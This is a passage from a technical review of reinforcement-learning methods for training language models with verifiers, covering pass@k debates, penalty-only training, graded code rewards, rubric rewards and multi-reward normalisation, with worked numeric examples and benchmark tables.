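The gradient of log p is also the average of ∇ log π over only the correct outputs, so it points in the same direction as training the policy to imitate its own correct outputs. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of this kind never lowers the success rate. It is also conservative, heavily penalizing large shifts of probability to actions that were rare before. In text generation, exact imitation would divide the probability of every correct output by p and set the probability of every wrong output to zero. Correct outputs would keep their relative probabilities, and the policy would not gain any new outputs.

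### The sharpening objection

Critics say that actual training has the same limit and, worse, fails to preserve the shares. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version with 128 samples per problem.

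A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guesses rarely pass a full test suite. Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is weaker. The base model gives the trained model's outputs high probability, but they tested this on only two problems.

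Six training algorithms gave similar results, but a model trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one scored higher than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward-based training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. They left open whether much longer training would change this.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) stresses that the loss at large k matters for systems that search with a verifier. The loss also matters for further training, since training cannot reinforce a solution the policy no longer samples.

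### Rare solutions lost in training

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trace part of the loss to group size. Suppose a prompt has success rate p, and a rare kind of correct solution accounts for a small part q of it. The chance that a group of G rollouts produces an update but contains no example of the rare solution is

(1 − q)ᴳ − (p − q)ᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is absent. The other two subtract the cases where the group is all correct or all wrong. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the chance of an update without the rare solution is 48 per cent with two rollouts, 84 per cent with eight, 52 per cent with 32 and 8 per cent with 128. Each such update raises the probability of the common solutions in the group, and the rare one can become less likely even as the total success rate grows. Small groups often give no update, and large ones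 usually include the rare solution, so the danger is greatest at intermediate sizes, which many researchers use.

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. At that setting, a group with one correct answer in eight keeps 94 per cent of its weight and a group with seven keeps 35 per cent, so the policy changes less on prompts it mostly solves. The table gives averages, in per cent, over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

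| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, 32 rollouts | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 38.6 | 70.3 |

F-GRPO recovers what GRPO lost at eight rollouts, but only to the level of the base model. GRPO with two rollouts beats the base model on both measures, which is evidence against treating the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling. Outside mathematics, all three trained models scored below the base model. On tests of instruction following, logic and science, pass@256 was 70.7 per cent for the base model, 67.3 for GRPO with two rollouts, 63.3 for F-GRPO and 55.9 for GRPO with eight.

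Forgetting alternative solutions cannot fully explain the drop in pass@k. Plyusov and colleagues also trained on mazes with exactly one accepted path each, and pass@k still fell during training. Since these mazes had no second solution to forget, the policy must have stopped solving some of them altogether.

### Evidence of new abilities

Training can make some problems solvable even when the total number of solvable problems falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Part of the gain may be chance. A model with a success rate of 0.001 on a problem fails 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time, and without any training it would have a 23 per cent chance of solving the problem in a second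 set of 256 attempts. Chance is a harder explanation to support for another experiment, in which training only on the hardest group of problems, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening can itself produce abilities that look new. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 90 per cent raises the overall rate to about 35 per cent. The model can now complete a solution it almost never completed before, even though no single step is new. If so, the two sides disagree partly about what to call a new ability. A language model typically gives every sequence some positive probability, so saying that the base model could already solve a problem means little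 without a limit on the number of samples.

Studies of the models' internals have not settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the final distribution of outputs but leaves the internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the model's processing, and neither study measures how often the base model could have produced the same solutions.

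The outcome also varies with the task. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites ProRL, a long training run that kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems near or beyond the base model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then trains by reward to consolidate what it learned. The new reasoning comes from the teacher, so this result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can extend what a model solves.

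## The case for training on wrong answers

Dynamic sampling, pilot rollouts and hints are all ways to find more correct outputs. Other researchers use the wrong ones, which a weak policy produces in large numbers. A "wrong" verdict is also often more reliable than a "right" one, because a single failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a program can pass many tests and still have one. GRPO already lowers the probability of wrong outputs, but only when the group also contains a correct one. These researchers make penalties most or all of the update.

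### Unlikelihood training

The idea is older than training with verifiers. Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) as a cure for language models that repeat themselves. At each position in a training text, their method lists some negative candidates, usually the tokens that have already appeared, and leaves the true next token off the list. It then adds a loss for every candidate c:

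unlikelihood loss = −Σ log(1 − π(c | text so far))

*Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) defines the full objective as the usual imitation loss plus α times this term, where the weight α varies with the task and the data. An unwanted token with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the term, and one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01. The penalty therefore shrinks as the unwanted token becomes less likely, which is not true of some later methods.

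Welleck and colleagues also applied the loss to text the model writes itself. According to *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021), the model continues a given opening, and the loss penalises every token that belongs to a repeated phrase. Training alternates equally between these updates and ordinary imitation. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended the loss to chatbots that copied too much from the conversation, overused common words or made logical errors.

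Unlikelihood training needs a list of bad tokens. A simple rule can find repetitions, but a verifier that rejects a program usually doesn't show which token caused the failure. Later methods therefore penalise every token of a failed output, including the correct ones.

### Two halves of the reward

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, give a correct output a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. The expected reward on a prompt is then

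J = P(correct) − P(wrong)

One half of this objective raises the probability of correct outputs, and the other lowers the probability of wrong ones. Researchers compared the two halves by training some models only on correct rollouts and others only on wrong ones.

The probabilities of a correct and a wrong output sum to one, so rewarding correct outputs and penalizing wrong ones would have the same gradient if it were computed exactly. They differ in practice because each training step uses a limited sample. Rewarding sampled correct outputs raises their probability, partly by taking it from correct outputs that were not sampled. Penalizing sampled wrong outputs lowers their probability and spreads it over all other outputs.

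When success is rare, the penalty gives a noisier estimate of that shared gradient than the reward does. The average of ∇ log π over all outputs is zero, so the average direction among failures is the average direction among successes, reversed and multiplied by p/(1 − p). At a success rate of p = 0.01, this factor is 1/99. The pushes from individual failures mostly cancel out, leaving only a small average push towards success, so each wrong output gives little information about where the correct ones lie.

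### How a penalty changes the next token

The network gives each token v in the vocabulary a score z_v, called a logit, and the token's probability is π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w), with the sum running over all tokens w. Suppose the policy sampled token y in an output that turned out to be wrong. Differentiating π_y with respect to each logit and stepping downhill changes the logits as follows, up to the step size:

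- the sampled token y changes by −π_y (1 − π_y);
- every other token v changes by +π_y π_v.

Penalizing a sampled token lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. Reinforcing a sampled token reverses both changes. The training software divides each probability by its value under the old policy, which removes the common factor π_y, the sampled token's probability, from the update but doesn't change the update's direction.

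In the median task, suppose the policy has written code to add the two middle values of an even-length list and is now choosing among four operators. Dividing by 2 with `/` and multiplying by 0.5 with `*` are both correct. The other two are wrong because `//` rounds the result down and `%` returns a remainder. The table shows each operator's probability, in per cent, before and after one update with a step size of 1.

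| Next token | Correct? | Before | After penalising `//` | After reinforcing `/` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/` | Yes | 50.0 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| `//` | No | 40.0 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| `*` | Yes | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| `%` | No | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Both updates have almost the same effect on `/` and `//`, but they differ on `*`, the rarer correct choice. The penalty leaves `*` at 8.0 per cent, while reinforcing `/` lowers it to 7.2, and repeated reductions could eliminate it. Nearly all the probability that `//` loses under the penalty goes to `/`, which was already the most likely token. If the most likely token had been another wrong one, the penalty would have strengthened that error instead. In some cases, penalties also lower the probability of correct answers.

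Zhu and colleagues argue that the formula also protects most of the reasonable tokens in a failed output. A closing bracket with probability 0.99 changes by 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.24 for `//`. The penalties also stop once the policy no longer makes the error. An entropy bonus, a common way to keep outputs varied, lacks this protection because it lowers the probability of tokens simply for being likely and can raise the probability of implausible ones.

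### Penalties alone in mathematics

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH's 7,500 training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They measured pass@k with k up to 256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and up to 64 for Qwen3-4B. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as percentages.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
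| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone nearly matched GRPO at pass@1 and, unlike GRPO, preserved the base model's pass@256 on MATH. Training with reinforcement alone also improved pass@1, but on MATH it fell behind the base model with only four samples, at 81.6 against 83.7 per cent. The policy's output entropy dropped quickly under reinforcement but stayed close to the base model's under penalties. The AIME figures at pass@256 are weaker evidence, because each of the test's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

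Trained with penalties alone, Qwen3-4B scored 94.0 per cent at pass@1 on MATH, compared with 93.9 with GRPO, while reinforcement alone did not improve the model. But Zhu and colleagues trained it with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, switched off. With the mode on, the model scored 94.5 per cent before this training. Penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had, which fits Zhu and colleagues' view that penalties refine existing knowledge.

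These results provide little evidence about tasks where correct outputs are rare. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63.2 per cent of the MATH test problems on the first attempt, so wrong answers were probably a minority of its rollouts in training too. Training on penalties alone also made performance decline after hundreds of steps.

Weighted-REINFORCE addresses this decline by keeping a small reward for correct outputs. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, and the weighted version gives a correct output a reward of λ, set to 0.1, and a wrong one −1. It had the best pass@k on MATH up to k = 64 (tying with PPO at k = 1), and Zhu and colleagues did not see the late decline with it.

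With one success in eight attempts, MaxRL gives the success seven times the weight of each failure, while Weighted-REINFORCE gives it a tenth of the weight of each failure. Weighted-REINFORCE also penalises groups in which every attempt fails. The results on MATH do not show which approach is better for hard prompts, because the policy was so often right.

### Tests on other models

How well penalties alone worked depended heavily on the starting model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with three models and a different set of mathematics problems. For comparison, they used DAPO, which trains on both correct and wrong rollouts.

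| Starting model | Correct rollouts only | Wrong rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves, but less than with both | Improves, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learns to guess answers without reasoning | No steady progress; output becomes garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gets worse | Gets worse |

Penalties alone matched DAPO at pass@32 only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models that Zhu and colleagues had used. That model had seen a great deal of mathematical reasoning before training by reward. The token formula suggests that this matters because a penalty shifts probability to alternatives that were already likely, which helps a model whose next-best choices are good. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled output of Qwen3-8B-Base to repeated penalties on its likely tokens, which eventually made irrelevant ones more probable.

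Tang and colleagues also measured how many short phrases in each rollout had not appeared in earlier rollouts, and penalties produced the most. They interpret this as the model discovering new reasoning, but garbled text is also full of new phrases, so a high count does not by itself show better exploration.

A milder preference for penalties gave better results. Tang and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that giving correct outputs half the weight of wrong ones worked best. Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives correct outputs a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, beat DAPO on all three models by 0.8 to 1.2 points on average over five benchmarks. Tang and colleagues' own method, A3PO, beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points. At the start of training, A3PO doubles the weight of unlikely tokens in correct outputs and likely tokens in wrong ones. The extra weight shrinks to zero over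 200 steps, because heavy penalties widened a mismatch between the probabilities computed by the training software and the generation software.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, offer an explanation for why a preference for penalties might help exploration. Consider a simplified policy that has a separate logit for each complete output b, and let C be the sum of the advantages in the group. For a small step size η, the logit changes by

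η (A_b − C π_b)

where A_b is zero if the policy did not sample b. Under GRPO, C = 0, so the logits of unsampled outputs stay where they are. If the trainer divides the correct rollouts' advantages by ten, C becomes negative. In a group with one success in eight, for example, it falls to −2.38. Every unsampled output's logit then rises in proportion to its probability, whether the output is correct or not.

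Yu and colleagues tested this tenfold reduction on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 77.2 per cent on MATH at pass@1, compared with 76.5 for GRPO, and 97.0 at pass@256, compared with 95.0. The pattern was similar on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the only model in these comparisons that neither belongs to the Qwen family nor derives from it. At k = 256, however, every trained version of the Llama model did worse than its base model.

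The reduction also made training less stable. Three of ten runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed, with a jump in the number of problems the model never solved. The formula shows how an error can grow. In the example with C = −2.38, the logit of a wrong output that the policy sampled once changes by −0.38 + 2.38π_b, so it rises if the output's probability, π_b, was above about 16 per cent.

In their mathematics runs, Yu and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the advantages of correct rollouts by the average reward of the current batch. Penalties dominate early on, and correct rollouts regain weight as the policy improves. None of ten runs collapsed, and the scores were about as good. On very hard tasks, though, this rule would give correct outputs the least weight when they are rarest. At an average success rate of 1 per cent, a correct output would keep a hundredth of its usual advantage.

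### Wrong answers from a teacher

Wrong outputs can also come from another model. Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and they usually throw away the teacher's wrong solutions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, kept them. They took solutions from a public collection of mathematics problems and trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters in two stages. The student first imitated 78,000 correct solutions. It then trained on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct solution y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻ to the same problem, using a loss they call REDI, for Reinforcement Distillation:

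loss = −log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| + α log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|

Here |y| is the length of a solution in tokens. With α = 0 this is ordinary imitation, and with α = 1 the penalty is as strong as the reinforcement.

Unlike the unlikelihood loss, this penalty has no floor, because the log-probability of a wrong solution can fall without limit. The loss keeps pushing it down with the same strength however unlikely the solution becomes. The teacher's wrong solutions also stay in the data, so the policy is still penalized for errors it no longer makes, which would not happen if it trained on its own rollouts.

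With α = 1 and a high learning rate, the student's accuracy rose quickly, then collapsed as the probabilities of both correct and wrong solutions plunged. Setting α = 0.8 prevented the collapse at the same learning rate. Xu and colleagues also trained the same starting student with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers and limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.3 per cent for REDI, 47.2 for DPO and 47.7 for α = 1 with a lower learning rate. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the wrong solutions at all rather than from the exact form of the loss.

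The student in that comparison started at 41.9 per cent, but it had not finished learning from the correct solutions. Further training on them alone raised it to 45.8 per cent, where its score levelled off. REDI raised this stronger student to 49.5 per cent, so 3.7 points is the fairer estimate of what the second stage added. DeepSeek's own student of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 48.6 per cent.

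The effects on variety were mixed. With 16 samples per problem, the stronger student's score rose from 56.7 to 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a gain of three problems, but fell from 95.6 to 95.0 per cent on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

### Verifiers that can only refute

Penalties have a further advantage when the verifier can detect errors but cannot certify success. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, a different team from the one behind REDI, call this one-sided verifiability. They describe a verifier with three probabilities:

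- q_neg = P(output is wrong | verifier rejects it)
- q_pos = P(output is wrong | verifier accepts it)
- r_neg = P(verifier rejects the output | output is wrong)

A verifier is one-sided if q_neg is close to 1 while q_pos is well above 0. The table gives q_neg and q_pos as percentages for outputs from Qwen3-4B before training.

| Benchmark | Verifier | q_neg | q_pos | r_neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
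| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 100 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 100 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 100 | 20.7 | 91.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and constraint checks | 100 | 73.0 | 34.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself | 95.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 |

Public tests are the examples that come with a programming problem. CodeContests has an average of 1.9 per problem, compared with 12 tests in the full suite. Every correct output passes the tests and constraint checks, so their q_neg is 100 per cent by design. On OlympiadBench, the model looks for a specific mistake in its own solution and accepts the solution if it finds none. The figures imply that it rejected only about 6 per cent of its solutions, although about half were wrong.

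TACO's figures imply that only about 6 per cent of the model's programs were correct, and that the public tests accepted about 18 per cent. GRPO would reinforce the accepted programs, even though nearly two thirds of them were wrong.

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) penalises the rejected outputs and never reinforces the accepted ones. Its loss comes from research on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular texts. Let Δ = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), the change in a rejected output's log-probability since the start of training. Then

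loss = (2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ))

and the strength of the push on log π(y | x) is 2/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). The strength is 1 at the start and fades as the output becomes less likely, so the penalty limits itself, much as the unlikelihood loss does. With β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, it has fallen to 0.54 when Δ = −10 and to 0.01 when Δ = −50. At Δ = −10 the output is 22,000 times less likely than before, which takes an average loss of only 1 per cent of probability per token in an output of 1,000 tokens.

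NOPO then multiplies each penalty by a group weight, (c/G)^γ, where c is the number of accepted outputs, G is the number of outputs in the group, and γ is normally 1. If the verifier accepts 4 of 16 outputs, each of the 12 rejected ones has a weight of 0.25. A group with no accepted output has a weight of zero, because it gives no indication of where the probability taken from the rejected outputs should go. The accepted outputs may be wrong, but Xu and colleagues use only their number, as a sign that the policy can solve the problem.

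With γ = 1, NOPO's first update matches the penalty part of Dr. GRPO's. Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant without the division, would also give each of those 12 outputs an advantage of −0.25. The methods diverge as NOPO's penalties shrink.

The group weight accounts for much of NOPO's advantage. On Qwen3-8B, average pass@16 over the five benchmarks was 48.3 per cent for GRPO, 49.4 for NOPO without the weight and 52.1 for the full method. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on TACO and tested it on three other programming benchmarks. Average pass@16 was 38.5 per cent without the weight, 41.4 with γ = 1, and 39.6 with either γ = 0.5 or γ = 2.

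The next table gives pass@16 for Qwen3-4B, in per cent, scored with full test suites or known answers that were not available during training.

| Training | TACO | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | ZebraLogic | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.6 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 46.9 |
| GRPO | 15.9 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 48.9 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 18.6 | 47.6 | 38.5 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 50.7 |
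| NOPO | 19.5 | 50.5 | 39.6 | 79.4 | 75.3 | 52.9 |

NOPO came first on every benchmark, but it led GRPO by less than a point on OlympiadBench, and on Qwen3-8B it scored slightly below GRPO there. A verifier that catches only about one error in ten supplies few penalties, so besides rejecting reliably, it must reject a good share of the wrong outputs.

Each model in the table was tested on the problems it had trained on, although it had no access to the full tests or answers during training. Results on new problems are more convincing. After training on CodeContests, NOPO averaged 29.5 per cent on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.7 for the base model and 23.3 for GRPO. On CodeContests, GRPO raised q_pos, the share of programs passing the public tests that were wrong, while NOPO lowered it from 20.7 to 16.6 per cent. Training lasted at most 150 steps, and Xu and colleagues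 kept the last version saved before the policy's entropy began to grow uncontrollably, so the results don't show that NOPO is stable over long runs.

NOPO improves little on the base model when each has only one attempt. On CodeContests, its pass@1 was 26.9 per cent, compared with 25.0 for the base model and 37.2 for GRPO. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0 per cent of the problems, the base model 51.1 and GRPO 48.5. NOPO solved 40 problems that the base model had missed in 512 attempts and failed on only two that the base model had solved. This helps someone who can check hundreds of programs against a full test suite, but a user who takes the first answer would do better with GRPO, even though some of the programs it reinforced were wrong.

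## The case for scoring kinds of failure separately

The penalties described so far treat wrong outputs much alike, although the software that tests a program also reports how the program failed. Many researchers think this wastes information. They want a reward that ranks near misses above nonsense and distinguishes between kinds of error.

### Graded scales for programs

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives each program one of four scores: −1.0 if it does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it runs but fails a test, and +1.0 if it passes every test. Used directly, these scores would penalise even the mildest failure. CodeRL therefore subtracts the score of a baseline program, which the model writes by always choosing the most likely next token. If the baseline program crashes, a program that runs but fails a test has a relative score of −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, and training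 makes the model more likely to produce it.

On the first attempt, CodeRL's 770-million-parameter model solved 2.7 per cent of the problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises and competition tasks. GPT-J, which is about eight times as large and was trained only by imitation, solved 1.8 per cent. CodeRL also had better pretraining and a second network that scored individual tokens, so the four-level scale explains only part of the difference. Among the variants that Le and colleagues compared, the one without a baseline lost the most accuracy. *RLTF* (2023) later criticised such rewards as still too coarse, because they do not depend on the specific error or its location in the code.

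A scale is useful only if it separates the kinds of failure that occur. Before designing a reward in *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) counted the failures of three open models on problems that require a program to read input and print an answer. The best model wrote valid Python 83 per cent of the time but passed all the tests only 14 per cent of the time. Of the failed programs, about 60 per cent printed a wrong answer, 25 per cent printed nothing, 8 per cent ran out of time, 5 per cent crashed and 2 per cent ran out of memory. CodeRL's scale would give the two largest groups the same score, although a program that computes the answer without printing it may need only one more word.

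SecureCodeRL gives 0 to a program that does not parse, 0.2 to one that parses, 0.4 to one that runs without an error and 0.6 to one that prints something. A program can earn up to 0.4 more, in proportion to the share of tests it passes. The evidence for this scale is very thin. Sijwali and Saha tested each version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on only 20 problems, and left a comparison with a pass-or-fail reward to future work. The best version wrote valid Python for 60 per cent of the problems, up from 45 per cent before training by reward, and passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other training runs lowered the share of valid programs to 15 and 25 per cent.

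### The median programs rescored

The table shows how the eight median programs score on both scales. For SecureCodeRL's scale, each kind of list counts as one test, and returning a value counts as printing.

| Rollouts | Result | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | CodeRL score | Advantage | SecureCodeRL score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Do not parse | −0.38 | −1.0 | −1.04 | 0 | −1.72 |
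| 2 | Crash on an empty list | −0.38 | −0.6 | −0.36 | 0.87 | +0.52 |
| 3 | Wrong for even-length lists | −0.38 | −0.3 | +0.15 | 0.87 | +0.52 |
| 1 | Passes every test | +2.65 | +1.0 | +2.35 | 1 | +0.86 |

CodeRL's scale separates all three kinds of failure, and the passing program keeps most of its advantage. But the scale ranks failed programs by type of error, which doesn't always match how close they are to being correct. A program that crashes only on an empty list needs one extra check, yet it scores below a program that returns the wrong answer for every even-length list.

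Counting passed tests has a different weakness, because the ranking depends on the test suite. Here the two kinds of program tie, each passing two of three tests. On a suite of five odd-length lists, five even-length lists and one empty list, the crashing program would pass 10 of 11 tests and the other program only 6.

SecureCodeRL's scale also gives five wrong programs a combined advantage of 2.58, three times that of the one correct program. Huang and colleagues showed that this can make a common near miss crowd out a rare perfect answer while the average reward rises. A large reward gap between the best failure and full success, like CodeRL's 1.3, reduces this risk.

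### A check for each kind of fault

A code interpreter can't sort the errors in prose, so researchers use a separate model or check for each kind. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues used separate reward models for faults such as false statements and missing information.

In a more recent example from image captioning, *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) breaks each caption into single statements and computes three scores. The first is the share of statements that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image. The second is the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption covers, and the third rates the clarity and fluency of the language.

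A comparison with CapRL shows what can happen when a reward measures only one kind of quality. CapRL, an earlier model trained to write captions that help answer questions about an image, scored 82.6 on that task, up from its base model's 70.0. But its captions were three times as long, and its rating in head-to-head comparisons fell from −34.0 to −50.6. When the reward used three scores, the same base model reached 75.0 on the questions and −3.8 in the comparisons.

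A rubric extends this idea to a list of criteria written for each prompt. A judge model checks the criteria one by one, and a formula combines its verdicts into a reward. An output loses points when it meets a criterion that describes harmful content.

### Rubric rewards for heart-disease questions

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with rubrics of at least four criteria per question. In their hybrid reward, s is the share of the available positive points that an answer earns, and v is the share of the possible negative points that it incurs:

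reward = max(0, 15s − 4.5v) + 5 if the answer is flawless

Suppose a rubric on chest pain gives 2 points for advising urgent evaluation, 2 for saying to call the emergency services and 1 for listing warning signs, and subtracts 2 for unsafe advice about medication. A flawless answer gets 20. An answer that covers only the first two items gets 12 if it is harmless and 7.5 if it includes the unsafe advice. The choice of weights determines how much completeness can offset unsafe advice. Here, an answer that covers all three items but includes the unsafe advice gets 10.5, while a harmless answer that covers only one of the 2-point items and the warning signs gets 9.

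The wording of a criterion must also match the sign of its score. The paper's example rubric assigns −2 to "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions". If a judge read this literally, an answer that avoided unsafe instructions would lose two points.

The model wrote six answers to one question at each of 1,000 training steps. Ahmadi and colleagues then scored the same 6,000 answers with several reward formulas.

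| Reward | Answers scoring above zero |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the whole rubric | 0.35% (21 answers) |
| Partial credit above a threshold | 10.0% |
| Plain proportional credit | 62.2% |
| Hybrid | 62.2% |
| "Neural" reward | 100% |

The pass-or-fail reward gave zero to answers that had earned as much as 92 per cent of the rubric score. At most 21 of the 1,000 groups contained a success, so at least 979 steps would have produced no update under that reward. This estimate comes from rescoring finished answers, and Ahmadi and colleagues report no model trained on the pass-or-fail reward. Plain proportional credit also gives 62.2 per cent, so the hybrid formula's bonus for perfection does not affect that figure.

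A non-zero reward does not guarantee useful training either. The "neural" reward scored every answer above zero, but the model trained on it did not do significantly better than the starting model. On 500 unseen heart-related questions, training with the hybrid reward raised accuracy from 36.2 to 49.8 per cent. Two formulas from an earlier project, *Rubrics as Rewards*, also allow partial credit but gave much smaller gains. A weighted sum of the criteria reached 39.6 per cent, and a single overall rating reached 41.2 per cent.

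The best result, 50.2 per cent, came from a reward with a bonus for questions with long rubrics. The bonus multiplies all six rewards for a question by the same factor, which GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation. This contradicts Ahmadi and colleagues' argument that the bonus strengthens the update on hard questions. The hybrid reward did about as well without the bonus. Both models took about 10 seconds per answer, compared with 6 for the models trained on the older formulas, and longer answers have more chances to satisfy criteria, whether or not they are better.

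One clinician reviewed 56 answers from the best model and found 61 per cent acceptable. Only one contained an incorrect fact. The most common fault, in nine cases, was failing to ask for missing clinical information.

### Normalising each score before adding

Trainers who use several scores usually add them and compute the advantage from the total. *GDPO*, a 2026 Nvidia paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, shows that this can erase the differences that the separate scores were meant to preserve. Suppose two rollouts can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. If their totals are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are again −1 and +1, and the rollout that meets both requirements gets the same advantage as the one that met only one.

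Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO, changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Add the resulting advantages for each rollout, with weights if some rewards matter more.
3. Normalise the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

After the second step, totals of 0 and 1 give −1 and +1, because only one reward differs between the rollouts. Totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2. (The paper divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which makes all these numbers smaller by the same factor.)

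Suppose each of the median programs earns one point if it parses and another if it passes every test. The table gives the advantages under both methods, before GDPO's batch step.

| Result | Total | GRPO on the total | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 | −1.46 | −2.11 |
| Parses but fails | 1 | +0.21 | +0.20 |
| Passes | 2 | +1.88 | +3.22 |

GDPO gives the rare success more relative weight, because passing has a smaller standard deviation than parsing. But it cannot recover every lost distinction. With equal weights, it does not separate three rollouts that earn one point each, two from one reward and the third from the other. Liu and colleagues say that it does, but each rollout's two normalised advantages cancel exactly.

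In a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It produced the correct format in 80.7 per cent of outputs with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Omitting the division by the standard deviation also separates reward totals of 1 and 2, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

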